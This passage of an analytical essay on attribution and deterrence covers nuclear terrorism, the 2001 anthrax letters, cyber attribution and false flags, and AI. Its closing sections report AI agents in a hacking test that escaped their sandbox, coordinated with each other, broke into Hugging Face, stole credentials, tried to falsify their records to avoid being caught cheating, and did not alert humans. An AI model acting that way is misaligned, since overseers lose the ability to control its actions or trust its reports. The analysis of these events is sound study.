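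The deterrence inequality supports them on one point, which is that attribution could be much less reliable than 97 per cent and still deter a government that values its survival. In the base case, where the attacker loses 100 to retaliation, a has to reach about 0.56 to deter. A state that helped with a nuclear attack would expect to lose far more. If it would lose 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, an a of about 0.06 would be enough (0.5 × 100 − 0.06 × 0.8 × 1,000 − 5 = −3).

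Their figures come from conventional terrorism, so they are weaker evidence about a nuclear attack than they look. Many of those attackers made little effort to hide their group's involvement, while a state that wanted to escape blame would look for a group with which it had no known ties. But the destruction of a city would set off a larger investigation than any conventional attack has, which could make the source easier to find.

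The short list of sponsors left out North Korea, the state that Levi considered most likely to sell a weapon. The United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2008 and put it back in 2017. A short list also makes it easy to blame an innocent government that is on it.

The argument does not cover theft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) states its main objection in its title. A government cannot be deterred from a transfer it does not know about, although the threat of retaliation might persuade it to guard its stockpile better.

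### Whether to punish negligence

Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiations with North Korea in 1994, proposed a policy he called expanded deterrence, meant to deter negligence as well as deliberate transfers. The United States would consider retaliating against a state whose material terrorists had used, even if the state had only failed to protect it. Investigators would no longer have to find out whether someone had given, sold or stolen the material, and every nuclear state would have another reason to lock up its stockpile.

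American policy moved partly in this direction. In October 2006 President Bush said he would hold North Korea accountable for any transfer. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state that supported or enabled terrorists seeking such weapons, which seemed to allow for punishing carelessness. Joseph Biden, then a senator, had called in 2007 for holding countries accountable if they wilfully neglected nuclear security.

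Levi agrees that states should answer for how they guard their stockpiles but thinks threatening to retaliate against Russia or Pakistan would make an attack more likely. Both governments already have reason to fear a nuclear attack on their own capitals, which would be far worse for them than anything the United States might do in response to an attack on Washington. A threat of military retaliation against Russia is not believable, and economic penalties are much weaker. The threat would also discourage both countries from letting American experts into their nuclear sites, since what the experts learned there could later help trace an attack.

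His most important objection concerns what a government would do if it discovered a theft. Suppose terrorists have a 50 per cent chance of carrying out an attack if the government keeps quiet, and a 20 per cent chance if it raises the alarm and other countries join the search. Punishment after an attack would do the government 100 units of harm. Investigators have a 30 per cent chance of tracing the material if nobody has reported it missing, but a government that reports the theft has identified itself as the source.

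| Policy | Expected punishment if it keeps quiet | Expected punishment if it reports the theft | Better for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish any negligent state | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Keeping quiet |
| Spare states that report a theft | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 | 0 | Reporting |
| Punish any negligent state, with an 80 per cent chance of tracing the material | 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Reporting |

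In the first row, the threat more than doubles the chance of the attack it was meant to prevent. Levi therefore wants the United States and its allies to promise not to punish any state for reporting a theft, which is a form of assurance. He would also rule out retaliation for lax security in most cases. Governments could instead press for better security, for example by making sales of nuclear technology to Russia or arms to Pakistan depend on it.

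The last row is close to his reasoning about North Korea, which he treats as an exception. He judged that the United States could trace North Korean material much more reliably, partly because of what international inspectors had learned there, so keeping quiet would gain the government less. He also thought North Korea's leaders might sell a weapon if they did not fear retaliation. For North Korea alone, he recommends something like Gallucci's policy, under which the United States would retaliate on strong but imperfect evidence, whether or not the leaders had authorized the transfer.

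He would still limit the U.S. response to non-nuclear strikes on military and industrial targets, without trying to overthrow the regime, because the United States would need the regime's help to find any other bombs already in terrorists' hands. Leaders who expect to be overthrown anyway have no reason to help.

Gallucci's approach is strongest where a government is careless because it has little to fear from terrorists itself. Levi accepts that Georgia and Kazakhstan are such states, but says they already cooperated well with the United States. This judgement applies to the governments of 2008 and could change under new ones.

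### The anthrax letters

A biological attack can be harder to trace than a nuclear one. People may fall ill days after exposure, and doctors may at first mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Laboratories also exchange strains, and microbes multiply, so the same strain may be growing in many places rather than coming from a single factory.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters used phrases that suggested a Muslim extremist had written them, and some commentators suspected Iraq. But the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research, and investigators came to suspect an American scientist.

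Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters first focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher. In 2002 the attorney general publicly described him as a "person of interest". The government never charged him, and in 2008 it agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million and cleared him. By then the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suspected Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010, but no court tested the evidence.

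The scientific part of the case depended on comparison samples. Microbiologists noticed that a few of the bacteria in the letters formed unusual colonies, and traced the differences to mutations. The FBI collected more than a thousand samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Only eight had all four, and according to the FBI, all eight descended from a flask that Ivins kept.

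A committee of the National Academies reviewed this work in 2011 and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, since someone would have had to grow new material from it. The sample collection was imperfect too, partly because the FBI had relied on laboratories to supply their own samples, and the culprit might have worked in one of them.

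Many people had access to the flask or cultures grown from it, so the FBI relied on ordinary detective work, such as records of who was in the laboratory at night, to identify a suspect. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had a career, a family and a home that he could lose if punished. Nobody knows what he expected, but later attackers could see from the inquiry that a culprit might stay free for years while the government pursued somebody else.

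### Recognising who designed a piece of DNA

The DNA of an engineered microbe used in an attack may hold clues to who designed it. Laboratories tend to reuse the same genetic parts and join them in habitual ways. Genetic engineering attribution uses software trained on sequences whose makers are known to detect these habits and rank laboratories by how likely they are to have made a new sequence.

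Most of this work uses plasmids, small loops of DNA that researchers deposit with Addgene, a non-profit organization that shares them. In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt reported that their neural network's first guess at which laboratory had made a plasmid was right about half the time. In a public competition two years later, the best entries chose the right laboratory first roughly four times out of five, from more than a thousand candidates, and included it in their first ten guesses about 95 per cent of the time.

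Those scores apply to laboratories that have already shared examples of their work, because the software cannot name a designer who is not in its database. The competition's category for unknown laboratories was made up of laboratories that had deposited only a few plasmids, whereas a secret weapons programme or a lone attacker may have deposited none. Suppose a tool always names a laboratory, and names the right one 80 per cent of the time when that laboratory is in its database. If only 30 per cent of attackers are in the database, the tool will be right in 24 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.3) and will name an innocent laboratory in the other 76 per cent.

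A result that excludes most laboratories could still save investigators months, provided they treat it as a lead. They would also have to consider whether the designer had copied someone else's habits or had trained in the laboratory that the software picked out. The method works only if the agent was genetically engineered, and scientists found no sign of genetic engineering in the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks.

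## Cyber attribution and the dispute over cyber deterrence

Investigators can use programmers' recognisable habits to help work out who broke into a computer network. William Lynn, then the American deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally has no return address (quoted by Baliga and colleagues). Governments have since named the culprits behind many large intrusions. Much of the debate about cyber deterrence is now over whether public blame harms the culprits enough to stop them.

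### How investigators trace an intrusion

An investigation often begins with a small technical trace, such as a suspicious network address or a file that matches known malicious software. Rid and Buchanan explain that investigators then look for computers and code that hackers have used before. Hackers operate through computers they have hijacked, rented or bought, and many reuse the same ones to save time and money. This reuse connects one intrusion to another, and a rental company may have kept the customer's details. Shared code can also connect intrusions, though a tool that everyone uses reveals little. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, shared rare components with a spying program called Duqu, so researchers were fairly confident that the same people had written both.

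Hackers' working hours can suggest where they live. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers who, according to the indictment, had set their systems to go quiet overnight, at weekends and at lunchtime, which matched business hours in Shanghai. Language can also be a clue. A spying program called Careto contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would probably not have used. Both kinds of clue are easy to fake. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing evidence usually came from mistakes. For example, the man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had also used in a post that gave an email address containing his real name.

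Investigators can sometimes trace a hacker to an employer. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's alias to a man whose online photo album showed military hats and an office building. The researcher matched the building to a Chinese army headquarters in Shanghai.

Governments can add evidence from spies, intercepted calls and satellites. After investigators discovered in 1998 that intruders were stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, American military intelligence checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Evidence from outside the hacked computers eventually pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies cannot gather such evidence, so Rid and Buchanan think that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. Even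 states can run short of experts or time, and careful attackers leave less evidence, though they may still make a mistake, and one can be enough to identify them. Lin argues that deterrence is possible because attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden.

### Olympic Destroyer and the forged clue

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in South Korea, malware knocked out the organisers' website, wireless network and other systems. Researchers called it Olympic Destroyer. Within days they had found code in it resembling the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

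The best clue, which seemed to point to North Korea, was fake. One file contained a hidden record of the programming tools supposedly used to build it, and this record exactly matched one in a file from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the record with the rest of the file and found that somebody had copied it from Lazarus, because the tools it listed could not have produced the file.

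The forgery showed that somebody wanted to blame North Korea, but it did not show who. Evidence against Russia came from an analyst at FireEye, an American security company, who connected servers behind the Olympic attack with servers that Russian military intelligence had used against American election offices in 2016.

A forger who plants several clues can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose North Korea and Russia are at first equally likely to be guilty, and investigators find three clues, each four times as likely to appear if North Korea is guilty as if Russia is. If the clues are independent, the odds that North Korea is guilty are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. But if a Russian forger would have planted either all three or none, they count as a single clue, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

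Olympic Destroyer is evidence that false flags are hard to execute, because the forger has to make every detail consistent. It is weaker evidence that they usually fail, since nobody can count the ones that succeeded. A false flag that fools people only briefly can still be useful if it delays the accusation until the public has lost interest.

### From attack to accusation

The table shows how long the American government took to officially blame another government for each of four attacks. NotPetya was a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software.

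| Attack | When victims noticed | Time until official blame | Public punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | 25 days (North Korea) | Sanctions in 2015, charges against one programmer in 2018 |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Nearly eight months (Russia) | Sanctions in 2018, charges against intelligence officers in 2020 |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 2018 | Two years and eight months (Russia) | Charges against the same officers in 2020 |
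| SolarWinds | December 2020 | Four months (Russia) | Sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats in 2021 |

The delays reflect political decisions as well as the time needed to investigate. Unnamed American officials were already blaming Russia for the Olympic attack within about two weeks. The SolarWinds hackers also had months before anyone started investigating, because the altered updates had been going out since March 2020.

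Attributing an attack quickly can lead to mistakes. Nye gives the example of a theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, which many people blamed on Russia. In 2015 the Justice Department identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. After the Sony attack, the government accused North Korea quickly but at first kept much of its evidence secret. Many technical experts doubted that North Korea was responsible until a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more believable but exposed a valuable source.

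In all four cases the United States identified a suspect and imposed some penalty, so the chances of identification (a) and retaliation (r) were not especially low. But the penalties were small compared with the damage, and the people charged were safe as long as they stayed in their home countries. If a and r are both 0.9 but the loss from retaliation (C) is only 20, the attack in the base case is worth 50 − 16 − 5 = +29 to the attacker, who goes ahead. Secret retaliation may have made the real C higher. Rid and Buchanan had warned in 2014 that states might stop fearing being caught if those caught faced few consequences.

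### Nye's wider deterrence

Nye argues in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that nuclear deterrence is a misleading model for cyberattacks. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack, whereas hacking is more like ordinary crime, which governments try to reduce without expecting to end it. He also argues that the concept of deterrence should include more than punishment. Denial discourages hackers by wasting their time and money, while entanglement and norms can restrain them even if nobody retaliates.

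Entanglement means that an attack would hurt the attacker because the two sides depend on each other. A Chinese attack that crippled the American power grid, for example, would damage an economy that China trades with. In the deterrence inequality, entanglement lowers B, the value of success. It can do this without attribution, but the entanglement may have to be strong. In the base case, an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of being caught refrains once B falls from 100 to below about 26, so the harm to its own interests would have to cancel roughly three-quarters of its gain. Nye acknowledges that entanglement may do little to restrain North Korea, which trades much less than China does.

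Norms work through reputation. A government that breaks a widely accepted rule may lose influence, but only if others have some idea who broke it. Nye thinks a ban on cyber weapons would be impossible to verify, because the same program can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. He prefers rules that protect certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime.

Nye's most promising example is commercial spying. In September 2015, after the United States had charged the five army officers and threatened sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed that China would not hack to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. China's stated policy had changed sharply, but Nye was less sure that its behaviour had. The agreement also shows how hard it is to separate his restraints from punishment, since the threat of sanctions helped to produce it.

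Some scholars object that this stretches the word "deterrence" too far. Nye replies that the word matters less than understanding what restrains people. But a government still has to know which restraint is working. If trade is preventing a Chinese attack on the grid, for example, cutting that trade could make an attack more likely.

### Lindsay on serious and minor attacks

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attribution becomes easier as the stakes rise. A more ambitious attack needs more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. Such an attack also gives the victim more reason to pay for an investigation and to accept the risks of retaliating. He concluded that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else", a line that Nye quotes.

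These illustrative numbers show how his argument works in the deterrence inequality, with V, the value of refraining, at zero.

| Attack | Expected gain (sB) | Expected punishment (arC) | Cost of trying (k) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing files | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 ≈ 2 | 1 | +13 |
| Hiding in a power company's network | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 40 ≈ 7 | 5 | +18 |
| Causing a deadly blackout | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 500 = 405 | 20 | −365 |

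Stuxnet supports the claim about ambition. It required detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably a set of the same machines for testing. Few governments and no private group could have managed this, so the list of suspects was short. Many people blamed the United States and Israel, but the expectation of blame had not prevented the attack. Iran could do little to punish either country, so a high value of a was not enough for deterrence.

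NotPetya is harder for Lindsay's theory to explain, because Russia was not deterred from launching an attack that did enormous damage. He could answer that it killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and that much of the damage outside Ukraine may have been unintended. But if attacks are classified as serious or minor only after seeing which ones happened, no attack could disprove the theory. It needs a definition of "serious" that a government could apply in advance.

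### The case for constant contest

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject deterrence as the main cyber strategy. Deterrence aims to keep rivals apart, but Fischerkeller argues in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that rivals cannot stay apart online because their networks are connected and constantly changing. Hackers can hide who they are, and can gain strategic advantages without doing anything that clearly counts as an armed attack. A state that waits for such an attack before responding will therefore lose ground to others that act all the time.

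Fischerkeller and Harknett's alternative is cyber persistence, in which the state would continually operate against its rivals' hackers, interfering with their work and gaining advantages of its own. They also expect regular contact to help establish which behaviour is acceptable. Most of this lowers s or raises k, so it can work against hackers who do not fear punishment, as denial can.

Their argument is strongest for spying and other minor intrusions, where restraint has been rare. It applies less clearly to attacks that nobody has carried out. A state could contest minor intrusions every day and still threaten severe punishment for causing a deadly blackout, so it can accept the case for persistence without giving up deterrence altogether.

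### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Microsoft publicly described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, in May 2023. American agencies later found that the group had access to the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organizations, in some cases for at least five years. Many of these networks held little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. Demarest (2024), in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says*, reported concern that attacks on such services could hamper an American military response.

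Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, spied on telephone companies. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American victims. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls and reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company that it accused of involvement. Later that year it reportedly dropped a plan for wider sanctions in order to protect a trade truce. China denies responsibility for both campaigns.

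The trade truce shows that entanglement can restrain the victim as well as the attacker. Entanglement may help explain why China has not used Volt Typhoon's access to cause a blackout, but it did not keep the group out of the networks. The norms that Nye describes did not clearly forbid either campaign. The American proposal was to ban damage to civilian infrastructure, which Volt Typhoon has apparently only prepared to cause. Salt Typhoon's spying was political rather than commercial, and the United States does that kind of spying too.

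Lindsay's argument fits both campaigns better, since China did the less serious things and refrained from the worst one. But China may not want to cause a blackout in peacetime anyway. It might want to during a war, perhaps over Taiwan, when the threat of punishment would be weaker. If American forces were already attacking Chinese ships and bases, retaliation for a blackout would add less to the harm China was suffering. Some marginal deterrence would remain, because the United States could still widen the war. Hiding in a network, as Volt Typhoon did, brings little punishment now but makes a much more serious attack easier later.

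Fischerkeller and Harknett would expect intrusions like these, and the United States has largely followed their advice. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* describes the policy of "persistent engagement" that the Pentagon adopted in 2018, under which US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, disrupts hostile operations at their source. The article credits the policy with successes against Islamic State propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs, but argues that the same methods are unlikely to substantially reduce Chinese hacking, because China draws on a huge network of contractors, universities and technology firms.

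Volt Typhoon's recovery supports that doubt. In January 2024 the American government announced that it had removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports that researchers have since traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

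Disruption works only if it happens often. After a security company exposed another Chinese army group in 2013, the group's known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for almost 160, according to Rid and Buchanan. If each disruption stopped a group completely for five months, defenders who disrupted it once every three years would still leave it active 86 per cent of the time (31 of 36 months). They would have to disrupt it every ten months to keep it inactive half the time.

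In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two Chinese hacking platforms. ABP Live's *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Operation Targeting Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve* reports that hackers had used these tools since at least 2018, the year persistent engagement began, and had tried and failed to enter the Senate's network as recently as March 2026. Years of persistent engagement did not make these hackers stop, but the policy may still have limited them, since nobody knows how much more they would have achieved if Cyber Command had been less active.

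Before the Trump administration published its new cyber strategy, Homeland Security News Wire warned that the strategy would rely too heavily on offence while the government cut staff and money for defence. The published *Cyber Strategy for America* also calls for stronger protection of power, water, hospitals and telecommunications, according to Blaze Media's *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026). A presidential order of August 2026 lets the government restrict foreign-made equipment in the power grid. These measures are forms of denial and will depend on funding. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, argue that the United States still lacks adequate defences and a credible deterrent. They recommend penalising Chinese operations and making American networks more resilient. Resilience would be useful under any of the three theories, and it would be the most important part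 of the strategy in a war, when threats are least reliable.

### What AI changes

AI makes it easier for attackers to imitate someone else. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, says that convincing false flags used to require considerable expertise, but AI can help attackers copy a rival's style, language and choice of infrastructure. Tim Chang of Thales says AI also helps defenders examine network traffic and recognise patterns. Both companies sell security products, and neither man gives figures. Still, a language model can write fluent comments in Korean or Russian, so language is a weaker clue than it was when investigators studied Careto.

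AI can also speed up the attack itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The hackers had pretended to be security professionals testing defences. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

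The same campaign shows how AI can help attribution. Because the hackers used Claude through Anthropic's service, the company had records of their instructions and accounts. An ordinary investigator has to infer an intruder's purpose from damaged machines, whereas Anthropic could read what the hackers had asked for. It closed the accounts and informed victims and the authorities. Such records could considerably increase hackers' fear of being identified if they believe that AI companies keep them and will share them.

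The records do not prove who sponsored the campaign. A hacker can open an account under a false name or use a stolen one, and a request to search a database may look the same whether it comes from a spy agency or a criminal. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but it published little of its evidence, and some security researchers complained that they could not check the claim. China denied involvement.

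Attackers can avoid leaving such records by running a freely downloadable model on computers they control. Blaze Media describes a Google report about a China-linked group that ran AI tools inside networks it had broken into, using its victims' computers and passwords. This also reduced the outside traffic that might have exposed the group. Company records may therefore help only temporarily, or only against careless hackers and those who need the most capable commercial models.

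Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, is more concerned about what attackers will be able to do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely had the broad and lasting effects people expected because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to affect all three problems, but mainly to relieve the shortage of experts.

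If he is right, AI would undermine one of Lindsay's reasons for thinking that serious attacks are easy to trace. Suppose only three governments could have carried out an attack, all equally likely, and investigators find a clue that is 20 times as likely to appear if one particular government did it as if either of the others did. That government is then about 91 per cent likely to be guilty (20 ÷ 22). If AI increases the number of equally likely suspects to 30, including gangs, the same clue makes that government only about 41 per cent likely to be guilty (20 ÷ 49), which is far too uncertain to justify military retaliation. Investigators would need better evidence, and some of the new suspects would have much less to lose than a government.

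Lindsay's other reason would still hold, because a victim would investigate a deadly blackout much harder than a theft of files. Nye also points out that hackers rarely understand the whole of a complicated network, so they cannot be certain how far the damage will spread or how long it will last. That uncertainty gives a government that trades with its victim a reason for caution, but it may not deter a group that wants as much destruction as possible.

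## Whom to punish when the attacker is an AI

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. Hugging Face could then hold OpenAI responsible, but OpenAI had not wanted the attack, and many of the agents had already stopped running.

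### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a running copy of a model that can use software tools. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a particular program by a particular route, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents with tasks like these looked for ways to cheat.

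METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Most of the agents seemed to be seeking information about the program that would score their work. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

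The agents did take one penalty seriously. Under their instructions, completing a task by the wrong route counted as failure, and they expected the scoring program to check their records, although OpenAI was not running that check. Many therefore tried to falsify the records. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent managed to alter some entries, though only in small tests. In the deterrence inequality, these agents were trying to lower *a*, the chance of being identified, so they could keep cheating.

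### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to similar activity in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and took it offline |
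| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

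According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not know whose it was. That became clear when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and the case might have taken much longer to solve if OpenAI had kept quiet.

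OpenAI now says some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

### What happened to the models, the staff and the company

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the research model's family and locked away the trained models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use, and METR relied on it to analyse the evidence about the attack.

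OpenAI could not have punished most of the individual agents. A large share of them stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. They included all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why the agents stopped.

OpenAI's report announces stricter procedures for staff, such as pausing an experiment if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It mentions no disciplinary action.

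The company faces several lawsuits. On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued it under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The new law removes one defence, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. The new law also refers to harm done to the plaintiff, but the agents hacked Hugging Face rather than LASST.

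Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, has called the attack foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

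Criminal law fits the case less well. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the agents' actions would probably have broken the main American hacking law if a human had performed them. But no individual directed the agents. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) he compared the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. Robert Morris, however, released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

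### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents built by other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others insist that they stayed within their instructions. Nobody can identify the agent that approved the plan, or say how many separate agents there were.

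The article distinguishes two kinds of identity a court might need to establish. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a responsible human, such as the user or someone at the company that built the agent. Thick identity picks out the AI agent whose goals produced the action. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough, because capable agents will sometimes do harm without asking or telling any human. A penalty could deter such an agent if it set back the agent's own goals, but penalizing a different AI would not deter it.

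Suppose one of the household's eighteen copies breaks the law, each copy cares only about its own fate, and the authorities delete one at random. With the other values from the base case, the guilty copy's expected punishment is 1/18 × 0.8 × 100 ≈ 4, so breaking the law is worth 50 − 4 − 5 = +41. If the authorities would delete all eighteen, breaking the law is worth 50 − 80 − 5 = −35, and a copy that expects the others to behave refrains. But collective punishment weakens assurance, as it does for a bomber's relatives. A copy that expects another to break the law faces −80 even if it refrains, so it does better by breaking the law too.

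OpenAI's discovery on 20 July largely settled the question of thin identity in the Hugging Face case, but thick identity is still unclear. One agent set up the main message board, another found the login credentials, and a third became an important coordinator of the attack. The same models also produced an agent that decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Shutting down a whole model stops the agents that refused to join an attack as well as those that joined.

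### Deleting one copy among many

Whether deletion harms an agent depends on what the agent wants. Suppose ten copies share a goal that each values at 400, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of achieving it. Deleting one copy lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from about 97.2 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰) to about 96.0 per cent (1 − 0.7⁹). If the deleted agent only wanted some copy to succeed, it loses about 5. If it wanted to be the one that succeeds, it loses 0.3 × 400 = 120.

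The table puts these losses into the base case as C.

| What the agent wants | Threat | C | Left side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody to achieve the goal | Deleting this copy | 5 | 50 − 3 − 5 = +42 | Attacks |
| To achieve the goal itself | Deleting this copy | 120 | 50 − 86 − 5 = −41 | Refrains |
| Somebody to achieve the goal | Deleting all ten copies | 389 | 50 − 280 − 5 = −235 | Refrains |

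Threatening to delete all ten copies works only if the retaliator can find every one. A missed copy might be able to make nine more, and then the deletions would only delay the group.

The second row also assumes that the agent does not count its copies as itself. If it does, losing one copy may matter to it no more than losing one of several offices matters to a company. Salib and Goldstein point out that identical copies that coordinate may count as a single decision-maker. A threat would then have to target what the whole group stands to lose.

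The Hugging Face agents give some evidence on this, because many risked their own tasks to help the others. Some ran experiments that could end their own run, to learn something the rest could use. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. One volunteer received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget and hesitated, but agreed after other agents urged it to make the sacrifice.

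This suggests that threatening to end a single run would not have deterred some of these agents. But several volunteers thought they had already ruined their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which may explain the behaviour even if the agents shared no long-term goal. And some agents put their own task first. One that had proposed a series of experiments dropped a risky version when its own turn came, because the experiment might have made it fail.

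The agents also resembled a loose organization more than a single decision-maker. They assigned work and respected some vetoes, but they also ignored requests to wait and overwrote each other's files. METR relied heavily on AI to read the records and warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. Deterring an organization usually means threatening its leaders, but the leaders here were runs that lasted a few days at most.

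### Seizing what an AI needs

An AI has no territory to attack, but it needs computers, electricity and network access, and it may also use money and online accounts. A retaliator could cut these off. Whether an AI would mind losing them depends on its goals, but the loss would stop it from acting.

How much a retaliator has to do and give up depends on who owns the computers the AI is using. OpenAI could easily shut down its research model because the model ran on OpenAI's machines, and the company lost only the use of that model. The agents had also taken over a computing environment that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face contacted Modal to lock the agents out, which took little effort because both companies wanted to help. An AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers in many countries would be much harder to remove. Each owner would have to find it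 and might have to interrupt a legitimate business, and a hostile government might refuse to cooperate.

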